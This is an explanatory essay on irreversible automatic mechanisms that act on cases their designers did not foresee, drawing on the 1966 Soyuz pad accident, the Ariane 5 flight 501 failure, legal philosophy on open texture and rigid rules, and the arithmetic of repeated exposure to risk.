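# Irreversible automatic mechanisms and the cases their designers did not foresee

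## What an irreversible automatic mechanism is

An irreversible automatic mechanism is a device, program or rule that acts by itself when a preset condition is met, and whose effect is impossible or impractical to undo. Examples include a land mine, a car's airbag, and a computer program that pays out money when a price crosses a threshold and cannot recall it. People build such mechanisms because a machine can act faster than a person or in a place where no person can stay, and sometimes because they want an action that no one can later call off. A widely held principle is that any such mechanism will eventually act on a case its designers did not foresee. An accident at a Soviet launch pad in 1966 is a good first example because participants left detailed accounts and the physics is simple enough to check by hand.

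### The Soyuz accident of 14 December 1966

The first Soyuz, a new Soviet spacecraft for carrying cosmonauts into orbit, flew without a crew on 28 November 1966 and was lost. Engineers had a second uncrewed Soyuz ready barely two weeks later. Its launcher carried an emergency escape system at the top, a solid-fuel rocket that pulls the capsule away from a failing launcher so that the capsule can come down by parachute. The designers meant it to save a crew on the pad as well as in flight. They did not expect to finish testing it until January, but the State Commission that oversaw the launches did not consider this an obstacle to an uncrewed flight.

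RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* uses the diaries and memoirs of those present to reconstruct what followed. After the final command, the launch sequence ran automatically. At ignition, the rocket's diagnostic system detected a fault in one of the strap-on boosters and stopped the launch. Investigators later traced the fault to an oxygen valve. The fire-suppression system put out the flames, and the rocket's onboard systems shut down. Anatoly Kirillov, the head of the launch team, judged the rocket stable and sent crews back to the pad to make it safe. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, walked close enough to touch the frost on its side. The crews began preparing to drain the fuel, and the arms of the service gantry started to rise around the rocket.

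The escape system and the flight control system's gyroscopes were still live on the rocket. The escape system kept its power because a crew might need it on the pad. The gyroscopes could coast for as long as 40 minutes after their power was cut. A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel that keeps pointing the same way relative to the stars, however the body around it moves. Sensors measured the angle between each wheel's actual direction and its intended direction relative to the rocket. In flight, a large angle meant that the rocket was veering off course.

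The rocket stood on the ground and turned slowly with the Earth, while the wheels kept pointing at the same stars, so the angle between them grew. About 27 minutes after the abort, the angle passed the limit and a signal triggered the escape system. Thirty-two explosive charges split the top of the spacecraft from the rest, and the escape rocket carried the empty capsule into the air. The capsule came down by parachute between 300 metres and a kilometre away.

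The fire began in the section that stayed on the rocket. According to RussianSpaceWeb's description of the escape system, its developers found in 1965 that they could not pull the whole nose fairing clear of the spacecraft's service module without a collision. They split the fairing in two so that the lower half and the module would remain on the rocket. An escape therefore tore the pipes that carried coolant to the module. The explosive charges lit the highly flammable coolant, and the pumps kept running and fed the flames. The fire reached tanks of hydrogen peroxide in the module and then the rocket's propellant tanks.

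It spread slowly at first. Most people had about two minutes to run, and most of them got away. Major Leonid Korostylev took shelter behind a concrete wall at the edge of the pad and suffocated. Officers later sent two conscripts to check the passages underneath, where oxygen vapour lingered, and both men died the next day.

### Drift or tilt

Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (NASA, 2000) counts Korostylev as the only death and gives a different cause. It says one of the rising gantry arms touched the rocket and tilted it past seven degrees, the angle at which the gyroscopes set off the escape system. RussianSpaceWeb treats the tilt as an early and rather improbable hypothesis, which Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, recorded in his diary. It instead follows Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, who credited the gyroscope specialist Nikolai Khlybov with working out the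 effect of the Earth's rotation.

A simple calculation supports Khlybov. The Earth turns a quarter of a degree a minute, or 6.75 degrees in 27 minutes, which is very close to seven. The check is rough, because the angle a gyroscope registers depends on how its axis lies. The apparent drift over 27 minutes is about 6.75° × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the wheel's axis and the Earth's. A wheel whose axis is parallel to the Earth's registers no drift, a level axis pointing east–west gets the full 6.75 degrees, and a vertical axis at the launch site, at about 46 degrees north, gets only 4.7. So the drift account requires a gyroscope in nearly the most favourable position, and perhaps a minute of drift before the abort.

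Still, it predicts roughly the right delay, while the tilt account leaves the delay to chance. The two accounts are also compatible, since once the gyroscopes had drifted more than six degrees, a small tilt would have been enough to trigger the escape system. In both accounts, the gyroscopes were active when they should not have been. According to NASA's history, Mishin acknowledged this on 16 December, calling the design fundamentally faulty because the gyroscopes could trigger the escape system even with all power to the booster cut.

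The engineers decided to block all in-flight emergency commands until lift-off was confirmed, and to add a way to switch off the escape system remotely after an aborted launch. They fitted the coolant lines with self-locking valves and fireproof insulation, put extinguishers in the fairing, and planned to use a non-flammable coolant from the eighth vehicle onwards. A live firing in April 1967 certified the changes, but Kamanin did not fully trust them. In April 1971, managers called off another Soyuz launch a minute before ignition after a cable mast failed to retract, and he thought the escape system might again go off on the pad, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

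### The parts of a mechanism

Any irreversible automatic mechanism has the same four parts as the escape system: something it senses, a trigger, an action and an effect.

The trigger is the condition that sets the mechanism off, as its sensors or inputs register it. For the escape system, it was an angle beyond the limit while the system had power. The designers cared about whether the rocket was out of control, and they used the angle as a stand-in because in flight the two go together. But the trigger could be satisfied without the rocket veering, if the sensors registered the angle that a veering rocket would have produced.

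The action is what the mechanism does, here firing the charges and lighting the escape rocket. The effect is what happens as a result, which also depends on the surroundings. On 11 December, three days before the accident, the Soyuz engineers fired the escape system in a live test at the Vladimirovka range. It cut the coolant lines and started a fire on the part left behind, just as it would on the pad, but the fire could not spread far because the prototype's peroxide tanks were empty and its pumps were not running. Nobody followed this up before the launch. The engineers thought a firing on the pad very unlikely, and the deadline left them no time for further analysis.

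The design model is the set of situations and assumptions that the designers had in mind when they chose the trigger and the action. The Soyuz design model evidently included a rocket going off course in flight and a crew in danger on the pad, but it did not include a rocket that sits on the pad for half an hour after an abort, with its gyroscopes coasting and its escape system armed. An unanticipated case is a real situation that falls outside the design model.

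### Broken mechanisms and working ones

The accident can easily be mistaken for one of the Soyuz programme's many equipment failures. A broken oxygen valve had stopped the launch. The first Soyuz had gone wrong largely because workers had assembled it incorrectly, so that its backup thrusters turned the ship in the opposite direction to the one commanded when controllers tested them. Such faults are departures from the design, and inspection can find them. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a routine test with pressurised gas would easily have revealed the wrongly installed thrusters, and engineers ran such a test on the backup propulsion system before the second launch.

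The escape system had no fault of this sort. The gyroscopes held their direction, the sensors measured the angle correctly, the signal arrived, the rocket lit and the parachute opened. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, a veteran of the programme, recalled, "While everybody was grieving, the SAS people were celebrating" (SAS are the Russian initials of the escape system). Comparing the hardware with its drawings would not have revealed the problem, which was in the drawings themselves. Spare gyroscopes would not have helped either, since every wheel with the same alignment would have drifted by the same angle.

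Better parts, more inspection and more spares make a mechanism more likely to do what its designers specified. If the specified behaviour is wrong in a particular case, these measures don't prevent it and make it more likely.

### Wrong firing and failure to fire

A wrong firing is one that should not have happened, given the mechanism's purpose. The escape system was meant to save a crew from a failing rocket, but on 14 December the rocket was standing idle on its pad with no crew aboard.

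The standard is the mechanism's purpose, and an unwelcome result is not enough to make a firing wrong. The first Soyuz, which flew under the name Kosmos 133, shows why. As it came back from orbit its path was too shallow and it began to overshoot Soviet territory towards China. A self-destruct system with 23 kilograms of TNT then blew up the capsule automatically, as Robert Pearlman (2016) relates in *Russia's Soyuz Spacecraft Marks 50 Years Since First Flight*. The engineers lost a capsule they had spent two days trying to bring home. But a capsule heading for foreign soil was presumably just what the charge was there for, and by that standard it fired correctly. (One can think the purpose itself a bad one. That is an objection to the people who chose it, and it would apply even if every firing were correct.)

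The opposite error is a failure to fire, in which the mechanism does nothing when its purpose requires it to act. Soyuz came close to this on 26 September 1983, when fire broke out on the pad shortly before launch with Vladimir Titov and Gennadi Strekalov aboard. The crew could not trigger the escape system, and controllers needed about ten seconds to do it by radio, according to NASA's case study of the fire. The capsule left about six seconds before the rocket exploded. In December 1966, even radio would have been unavailable. Chertok reported after the accident that the design bureau had never drawn up criteria for firing the escape rockets by radio, and that the channel was out of order at the time.

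Making a mechanism less likely to fire wrongly can also make it more likely to fail when it is needed. Blocking the gyroscope signal until lift-off, for example, makes a wrong firing on the pad less likely, but also removes one way the system could fire in a real emergency there. Some changes reduce one error without increasing the other, and the coolant that does not burn is better still, because it makes a wrong firing less deadly without changing the trigger. But when a designer can only make the trigger stricter or looser, reducing one error increases the other. An assessment of a safety device therefore has to consider its wrong firings together with how many people it saved and how many it would have failed to save with a stricter trigger.

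### How irreversible, how automatic

A mechanism can be more or less automatic, and its effects more or less irreversible. The commission expected the pad to be out of use until at least May 1967, and the programme had lost a rocket and most of a spacecraft. Time and money could make up for those losses, but not for the deaths of the three men. Effects range from those that a switch can reverse, through losses that someone can repair or pay for, to deaths. The definition includes the phrase "at a tolerable cost" because somebody rich and patient enough can make good almost any material loss. Under this definition, the same effect may be reversible for a government and irreversible for a family.

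"Automatic" means that no person decides, at the time, whether to act in this particular case. The self-destruct charge on Kosmos 133 needed no human command. The Soyuz escape system fired by itself in 1966 and on a human command in 1983, so the same design can be more or less automatic depending on how the command arrives. A mechanism can be automatic even when people are present and have time to intervene. In 1966 dozens of people were standing around the rocket, and the escape system did not fire for 27 minutes. In principle, someone could have cut its power at any time up to the point of action, the last moment at which the action can still be withheld. Nobody did, because nobody knew that an angle was slowly approaching a limit.

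### The principle and its four claims

In one sentence, the principle is that any irreversible automatic mechanism will in time meet a case that its designers did not foresee, act on it as though it were an ordinary one, and do harm that nobody can undo. It rests on four separate claims:

1. Among the cases that the mechanism could meet, there are some that its designers did not foresee.
2. At least one of these will occur while the mechanism is in service.
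3. The mechanism cannot recognise the case as different, so it acts as usual.
4. Nobody can undo the harm that results.

The principle needs all four, and each can be false while the others are true. A mechanism might go out of service before any strange case occurs, or it might act on a strange case and do no harm. The Soyuz accident satisfies all four, so it is a good illustration, but it is rather weak evidence, since people wrote about this launch precisely because it went wrong. It doesn't show how many armed escape systems have sat on launch pads without incident.

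The accident helps to show how much each claim asserts, starting with the first. Every engineer at the bureau knew that the Earth turns, and the gyroscope specialists knew that their wheels keep spinning after the power goes off. Apparently nobody had put the two facts together for a rocket that stays on the pad. So the designers could have foreseen this case, and much depends on whether more effort would always have been enough or whether designers will miss some cases however hard they look.

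The second claim is about frequency, and "will occur" is a strong claim about a rare event. The Soyuz engineers believed that a firing on the pad was very improbable, but it happened at the second launch attempt. Their estimate may have been sensible for the causes they had considered, but it could not account for one they had not thought of.

As for the third claim, one more input was enough to tell this case from a real emergency in flight, and the engineers decided to require confirmation of lift-off. They knew which input to add because they had just investigated an accident. The claim is most plausible for the next unanticipated case, for which nobody has yet added an input.

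The fourth claim is about the surroundings at least as much as the mechanism. The firing on 11 December did little damage. On 14 December the tanks were full, the pumps were running and people were at work around the rocket. If the crews had still been in their bunker, the programme would probably have lost only a rocket and a launch pad in the same firing.

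## Why designers cannot list every case in advance

The Soyuz engineers could have foreseen the firing of 1966, but on the strong reading of the principle's first claim, any list of cases will be incomplete, however hard the designers work on it. Philosophers of law have long argued about this, because people who write statutes, like designers of automatic mechanisms, fix a condition and a consequence in advance for cases they will not be there to judge.

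### General rules and particular cases

Aristotle gives an early version of the argument in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The legislator therefore chooses a rule that is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs rather than to the legislator. His remedy is equity, which corrects a law where its generality makes it wrong. A judge who meets a case the legislator overlooked should decide it as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

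The remedy requires someone to look at the case before the law takes effect. An irreversible automatic mechanism has no such person, so its designers must build in exceptions beforehand or do without them.

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why designers cannot provide for every case in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he names two handicaps of anyone who makes rules for the future: ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule-makers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they decided that a quiet park was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers did not think of toy cars, and perhaps could not have, which is ignorance of fact. Their aim is also indeterminate, because they never decided how much quiet they would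 give up for a child's pleasure. Since their intentions cannot settle the case, somebody now has to weigh the two interests and choose, and that choice makes the aim more definite.

Lawmakers can avoid having to choose later by fixing a strict definition at the start. They might declare that anything with wheels and a motor is a vehicle, regardless of its other features. Hart grants that this makes the rule more predictable. But lawmakers then settle future cases "in the dark", and the rule will cover some that they would have wanted to leave out. Legal systems have other techniques for subjects that vary a great deal. A legislature can require "safe systems of work" and let an agency fill in the details after studying the industry. Courts can ask whether a driver took reasonable care, which usually means stopping to look and listen, but perhaps not when a passenger is bleeding to death.

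A trigger is a strict definition of the kind Hart warned about. Sensors cannot measure reasonable care, so designers replace it with a measurable quantity and a limit. Every reading is then either past the limit or not, even when the case itself is doubtful. By setting the limit, the designers decide all the doubtful cases in advance, including those they never thought of.

### Open texture

Hart called the uncertainty at the edge of a rule its open texture, a phrase he took from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann introduced it in 1945 to attack the view that a statement is meaningful only if observation could conclusively verify it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the facts determine whether the term applies. Suppose someone sees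 and strokes what seems to be a cat, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The ordinary use of the word "cat" does not determine whether it was a cat, because people who use the word assume that cats do neither.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing on a minimum height, such as 1.835 metres. "Gold" already has an exact test, yet chemists might one day find a substance that passes every such test and also gives off a new kind of radiation. A stricter definition would not rule out all such surprises, since nobody knows what the next one will be. Margalit argues in *Open Texture* that no rules can fix a term's use in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all.

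Many philosophers reject the gold example. On a view that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of ordinary gold, and scientists can find out what that nature is even when speakers are unsure how to apply the word. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics but reply that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what anyone can know.

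Even if Waismann is right, his argument alone proves little about machines. It shows that a puzzling case is always possible, but only in a sense broad enough to include a cat coming back to life. A well-designed trigger also avoids words like "cat" in favor of conditions such as an angle of seven degrees, which has hardly any open texture.

Shapiro and Roberts also observe that open texture often comes to light when something everybody took for granted stops being true, and this observation applies better to designers. They borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so nobody had to say which of the two made her the mother until medicine made it possible for different women to do each. Designers rely on the same sort of coincidence whenever they measure one thing as a stand-in for another, as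 the Soyuz engineers did with the gyroscope angle. Even a precise measurement can stop matching what it stands for.

Hart's use of "open texture" has caused a good deal of confusion. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, notes that Hart once wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" without making clear whether he meant one thing or two. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different phenomena, and attributes much of the confusion to the translation. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts", but the English version doesn't mention concepts.

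Hart's version is more useful for mechanisms because part of it does not depend on language. Rule-makers with a perfect vocabulary would still not have decided how to treat the toy car.

### The war memorial, the sleeper and the murderer

A rule can also go wrong when nobody doubts what its words mean. The American legal philosopher Fuller (1958) made this point in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to the lecture in which Hart first used the vehicles example. Suppose some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbours who find it ugly invoke the ban on vehicles. Fuller thought that nobody could say whether the ban applied without asking what it was for.

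Schauer thinks Fuller misdescribed his own example. The truck is a problem only because it is plainly a vehicle, whereas a memorial bed of poppies would raise no problem under the rule. The law gives the wrong result even though its language is clear. Because one could dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, Schauer prefers another of Fuller's cases, a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and releases the first has been unfaithful to the law.

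A sleep detector wired to an automatic fine would wrongly fine the passenger, who was asleep, and fail to fine the man with the blanket, who was awake. A more accurate detector would make the same two mistakes, because even the original would correctly detect who was asleep.

New York's highest court faced a real case of this sort in 1889. Francis Palmer, a farmer, had left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned his grandfather for fear that he would change the will. Elmer served four years for second-degree murder. The daughters sued, although the will was valid and the statutes on wills made no exception for murderers.

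Writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl conceded that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the property, but he declined to read them that way. Citing Aristotle on equity, he asked what the lawmakers would have said about this case if asked, and he found it inconceivable that they would have rewarded the murderer. He also relied on a common-law maxim that nobody may profit from their own crime. Judge Gray dissented. He argued that the legislature had laid down exactly how people make and revoke wills, and that a court that added an exception was rewriting the dead man's will and imposing a new penalty on Elmer. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, most American courts at first rejected the ruling because they were concerned that the judges had overreached.

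Legislators elsewhere had foreseen cases like Elmer Palmer's. Earl points out that Roman law and the Code Napoléon barred murderers from inheriting from their victims. He says New York's lawmakers knew those codes and evidently thought that the common law already covered the point. On his account, then, they left the exception out because they trusted judges to supply it. That is reasonable when a judge will hear any dispute, but it would be a mistake in a contract written in computer code that transfers the estate as soon as someone registers the death.

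### Three kinds of unanticipated case

These examples differ in what the designers were missing, and so in what could have helped.

Sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact. Waismann's radiating gold would be an example. The Soyuz firing was a weaker example, since the engineers missed a consequence of facts they knew. Research, testing and experience reduce the number of such cases, but they do not show how many are left, because people cannot count cases they have not thought of.

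Designers sometimes know of a possible case but judge it too unlikely to provide for. They are often right to leave it out, since every extra provision costs money and adds something else that can break. Because they had already thought of the case, any mistake is in their estimate of its likelihood or in failing to revise that estimate when circumstances change.

And sometimes the facts are available but the designers have never settled what they want. The toy car is like this. No amount of testing will help, because a test can only compare what a mechanism does with what somebody wants it to do. Even the idea of a wrong firing becomes shaky here, because for an unsettled case the mechanism's purpose gives no verdict. If an automatic barrier at the park gate crushed the toy car, people would have to decide afterwards what the barrier had been for. (They would presumably decide quickly.)

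A trigger leaves out an aim that nobody has yet discovered just as surely as one that nobody has chosen. Designers therefore gain little from knowing whether any aim is really unsettled in this way, though for lawyers this is a serious dispute about what judges do. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, held that judges in hard cases are still applying standards that bind them. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, retells Dworkin's comparison of two orders a lieutenant might give a sergeant. "Take the five most experienced men" requires judgement but supplies a standard, while "pick any five" supplies none. Dworkin accused Hart of putting judges in the position of the sergeant with no standard, and Shiner thinks the accusation fails.

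### Ariane 5 flight 501

Engineers, like lawmakers, can miss cases, even though they work with measurable quantities and can test what they build. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European satellite launcher Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

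The rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, one active and one running as a spare, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate its orientation and movement. Both ran a routine that aligned their instruments while the rocket stood on the pad. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had arranged this more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane models, so that they could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

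One of the routine's results was the horizontal bias, a value related to the horizontal speed that the unit sensed. The software held it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. After about 37 seconds, the value was too large for the 16-bit integer, and the conversion caused an error.

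The engineers had considered errors of this type. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

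The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception (an error that a program detects while running) by reporting a failure, saving a record and stopping its processor. This automatic shutdown was irreversible in flight, because restarting was not feasible when the unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation.

The shutdown was designed for random hardware faults, and for those it made sense. Suppose each unit fails on one flight in a thousand, independently of the other. Both then fail on only one flight in a million, so it is safe to switch off a suspect unit and rely on the spare. But both units ran the same software and sensed the same motion, so the spare had already stopped for the same reason, one 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main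 computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the airflow, and the boosters tore loose. That triggered the self-destruct system, which worked correctly.

Flight 501 is better evidence that a good list of cases can go out of date than that some cases are impossible to list. The engineers already had the trajectory, and the Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. The margin of safety had evidently been sufficient on Ariane 4, but the source code contained no reference to the reasons for relying on it, so the people who reused the code inherited the decision without those reasons. The Board wanted every critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits.

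*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, describes two kinds of repair. Switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and testing the units on real trajectories deal with the case that had just occurred. Keeping the processor running after a fault also helps with cases nobody has thought of, because the unit continues to give its best estimate even if the error is misdiagnosed. This second repair is more interesting because it doesn't require designers to list more cases, although a unit with a genuine hardware fault may go on sending bad figures.

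### The case for rigid rules

Schauer accepts everything so far and still wants rigid rules. He argues that we should tolerate the bad results a rule's wording sometimes produces, because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite the rule to suit what they believe is best. They may be mistaken, and someone with the power to make good exceptions can also make bad ones. American courts often accept such results. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), it protected the habitat of a three-inch fish at a cost of millions of dollars.

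An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in one case in 1,000. Officials with discretion would correct 90 per cent of those errors, but they would make a mistaken exception in one ordinary case in 100. Over 100,000 cases, the rigid rule makes 100 errors. The officials make 10 errors in the unusual cases and 999 in the ordinary ones. Discretion is better only if an error in an unusual case is, on average, more than about eleven times as bad as an error in an ordinary one.

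So the existence of unlisted cases is not enough to condemn a mechanism. The comparison depends on how often they occur, how bad the errors are and how well the alternative would do. Irreversibility affects how bad the errors are. When Congress's rigid rule led to a bad result in the ruling about the fish, Congress amended the law the same year. The designers of an irreversible mechanism can also amend its trigger, but only for the next case. Where a wrong firing kills someone, a ratio of eleven to one may be easy to exceed, unless the mistaken exceptions would also kill people.

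### Closed worlds and what a proof covers

Hart's own concession that the inability to foresee varies from one field to another is in some ways more damaging to the strong claim. He says that if the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and every way they could combine, lawmakers could provide for every case in advance. He calls this a world fit for "mechanical" jurisprudence and says that it is plainly not ours. But lawmakers can still ban killing outright, because very little outweighs a human life and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. They can also decide which side of the road people drive on, since the choice hardly matters as long as everybody makes the same one.

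The first claim of the principle is false within some artificial systems, which come very close to Hart's finite world. The rules of chess fix every feature of a position that counts, and no piece turns out to be something else. A simple logic circuit with 16 two-valued inputs and no memory has 65,536 possible input combinations, and a computer can check them all in an instant. For larger systems, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried.

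A proof about a system has the form "if assumptions A hold, then system S has property P". To prove the Ariane conversion safe, an engineer would have had to show that the horizontal bias always stays between −32,768 and 32,767, which requires a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed. The proof could have succeeded if it assumed a limit that held for Ariane 4, but it would have failed if it used the Ariane 5 trajectory. An engineer who assumed no trajectory would have got stuck and had to write down the missing assumption where reviewers could see it.

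The specification required the processor to stop after any exception, and the supplier built a unit that did so. A valid proof of that property would have certified the shutdown that doomed the rocket. Formal verification cannot establish that the assumptions (A) are true or that the property (P) is the one people need. A can be false because of an unknown fact or a dismissed possibility, and P is incomplete if the aim is unsettled.

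Railway signalling has the same boundary. An interlocking is the logic that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. It has a finite number of states, and engineers can prove that it never permits a route into a section of track that it registers as occupied. On many lines, however, it registers a train only when the wheels complete an electrical circuit between the rails, and rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the track. The proof covers every combination of inputs, but an undetected train produces the same input as an empty track.

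## Whether a wrong firing is bound to happen

An unlisted case can do harm only if it turns up while the mechanism is in service, and the principle's second claim is that one will. The usual argument is that a mechanism that runs the same risk over and over will eventually go wrong, however small the risk is. This argument is valid, but its premises are often false.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

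Call each occasion on which a mechanism could fire wrongly an exposure. It may be a flight, a year in a warehouse or a single sensor reading. If p is the chance of a wrong firing at each exposure, the chance of getting through one safely is 1 − p. If the exposures are also independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one wrong firing is therefore

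1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong firing in 1,000 exposures is 63 per cent. The average number of wrong firings is exactly one, but the chance is below 100 per cent because some runs of 1,000 exposures have more than one and others have none. The chance is also 63 per cent for 10,000 devices that each stay in service for ten years and have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of firing wrongly, because over 100,000 device-years they too average one wrong firing. The manufacturer is therefore more likely than not to see a wrong firing, although each owner's risk over the ten years is only 1 in 10,000.

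Here, "eventually" means only that the formula approaches 1 as n grows without limit, for any p above zero. This requires p to stay constant, the exposures to continue forever, and each exposure to be independent of the others.

### When the risk shrinks

If engineers halve the risk of a wrong firing every year, starting from 1 per cent, the yearly chances are 1, 0.5, 0.25 per cent and so on, which add up to 2 per cent. The chance that the mechanism ever fires wrongly cannot exceed that sum, and it comes to 1.99 per cent. The mechanism will therefore probably never fire wrongly, even though it stays in service forever and the yearly risk never reaches zero.

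People have argued about nuclear war in the same terms. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (Taipei Times, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye reports that C.P. Snow, an English novelist trained as a scientist, predicted in 1960 that a nuclear war would break out within ten years and called this "a mathematical certainty". Nye also quotes a more hopeful calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin started from a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year, cut it each year to 80 per cent of the previous year's figure, and arrived at a 5 per cent chance for all time.

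*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows that if an event's yearly probability falls by a constant factor each year, the probability that it ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. That eventual probability goes to 1 if the yearly probability is not reduced, or if the reductions themselves fade at a constant rate. For example, if a yearly risk of 1 per cent is cut by 50 per cent, then 25 per cent, then 12.5 per cent and so on, it levels off at about 0.29 per cent, and the event becomes more likely than not after roughly 240 years.

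Whether a wrong firing is bound to happen therefore depends largely on whether real risks keep falling at a steady rate, and the evidence suggests that software risks don't. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyse the testing of a command and control system with a model that assumes engineers try to correct each fault as it appears. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and in some systems with a long history of repairs the expected gain from one more is zero. This pattern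 looks more like the fading reductions than steady halving, so the probability of an eventual wrong firing goes back to 1, though the firing may not happen for centuries.

### When the exposures run out

Many mechanisms are retired long before they would be expected to fail, and aviation regulators rely on this openly. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, which means a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. For one system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10 per cent, so the type will probably be retired first. But an aircraft has many critical systems, and if ten of them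 only just meet the requirement and fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure rises to 63 per cent.

Retiring a mechanism helps only if someone disarms or removes it. A device abandoned while still armed continues to accumulate exposures, usually with less maintenance and in surroundings that nobody is watching.

### When exposures share a design, or the world changes

Copies of a mechanism share a design, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose experts are 90 per cent sure that a design can never fire wrongly, and believe that if it can, it does so once in 100 exposures. The average chance per exposure is then 1 in 1,000, as in the first example. Over 1,000 exposures, however, the chance of at least one wrong firing is only 10 per cent. The average number of wrong firings is still one, because there is a 10 per cent chance of about ten.

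Dependence of this kind makes a wrong firing less certain but does not make the mechanism any safer on average. Independent failures may even be preferable, since a society can often cope with one accident at a time but not with ten at once. Among safeguards, the same dependence produces common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Ariane 5 lost both its reference units this way, within a tenth of a second of each other.

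The possibility that p is exactly zero also limits the risk. Bishop and colleagues show that if a system has a 90 per cent chance of containing no dangerous fault, its chance of never failing stays above 90 per cent however long it runs. They think such confidence is realistic only for very simple systems. For wrong firings, p is zero only if no situation outside the design model can set off the trigger by mistake. That is believable for a logic circuit with a fixed set of inputs, but much less so for a device outdoors among people.

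The risk can also rise while the mechanism stays the same. At a constant 1 in 100,000 per year, a wrong firing becomes more likely than not after about 69,000 years. If changes in the surroundings double the chance every year, it takes only sixteen years. Sometimes the change is abrupt. The unprotected number conversion had done no harm on Ariane 4, but Bishop and colleagues gave a 100 per cent probability that the first version of Ariane 5's control system would destroy the rocket.

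### What a clean record proves

Engineers could settle much of this by measuring p, but a good mechanism rarely fires wrongly, so they have little data. If it has gone through n exposures without a wrong firing, the observed rate is zero, but p is probably higher. Statisticians therefore find the largest p that would still give such a run at least a 5 per cent chance, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 exposures without a wrong firing, p could still be as high as 1 in 333.

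Self-driving cars show how demanding this is. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their makers would need 275 million miles without a death, according to a calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite. This is the 3/n rule applied to a death rate slightly above one per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

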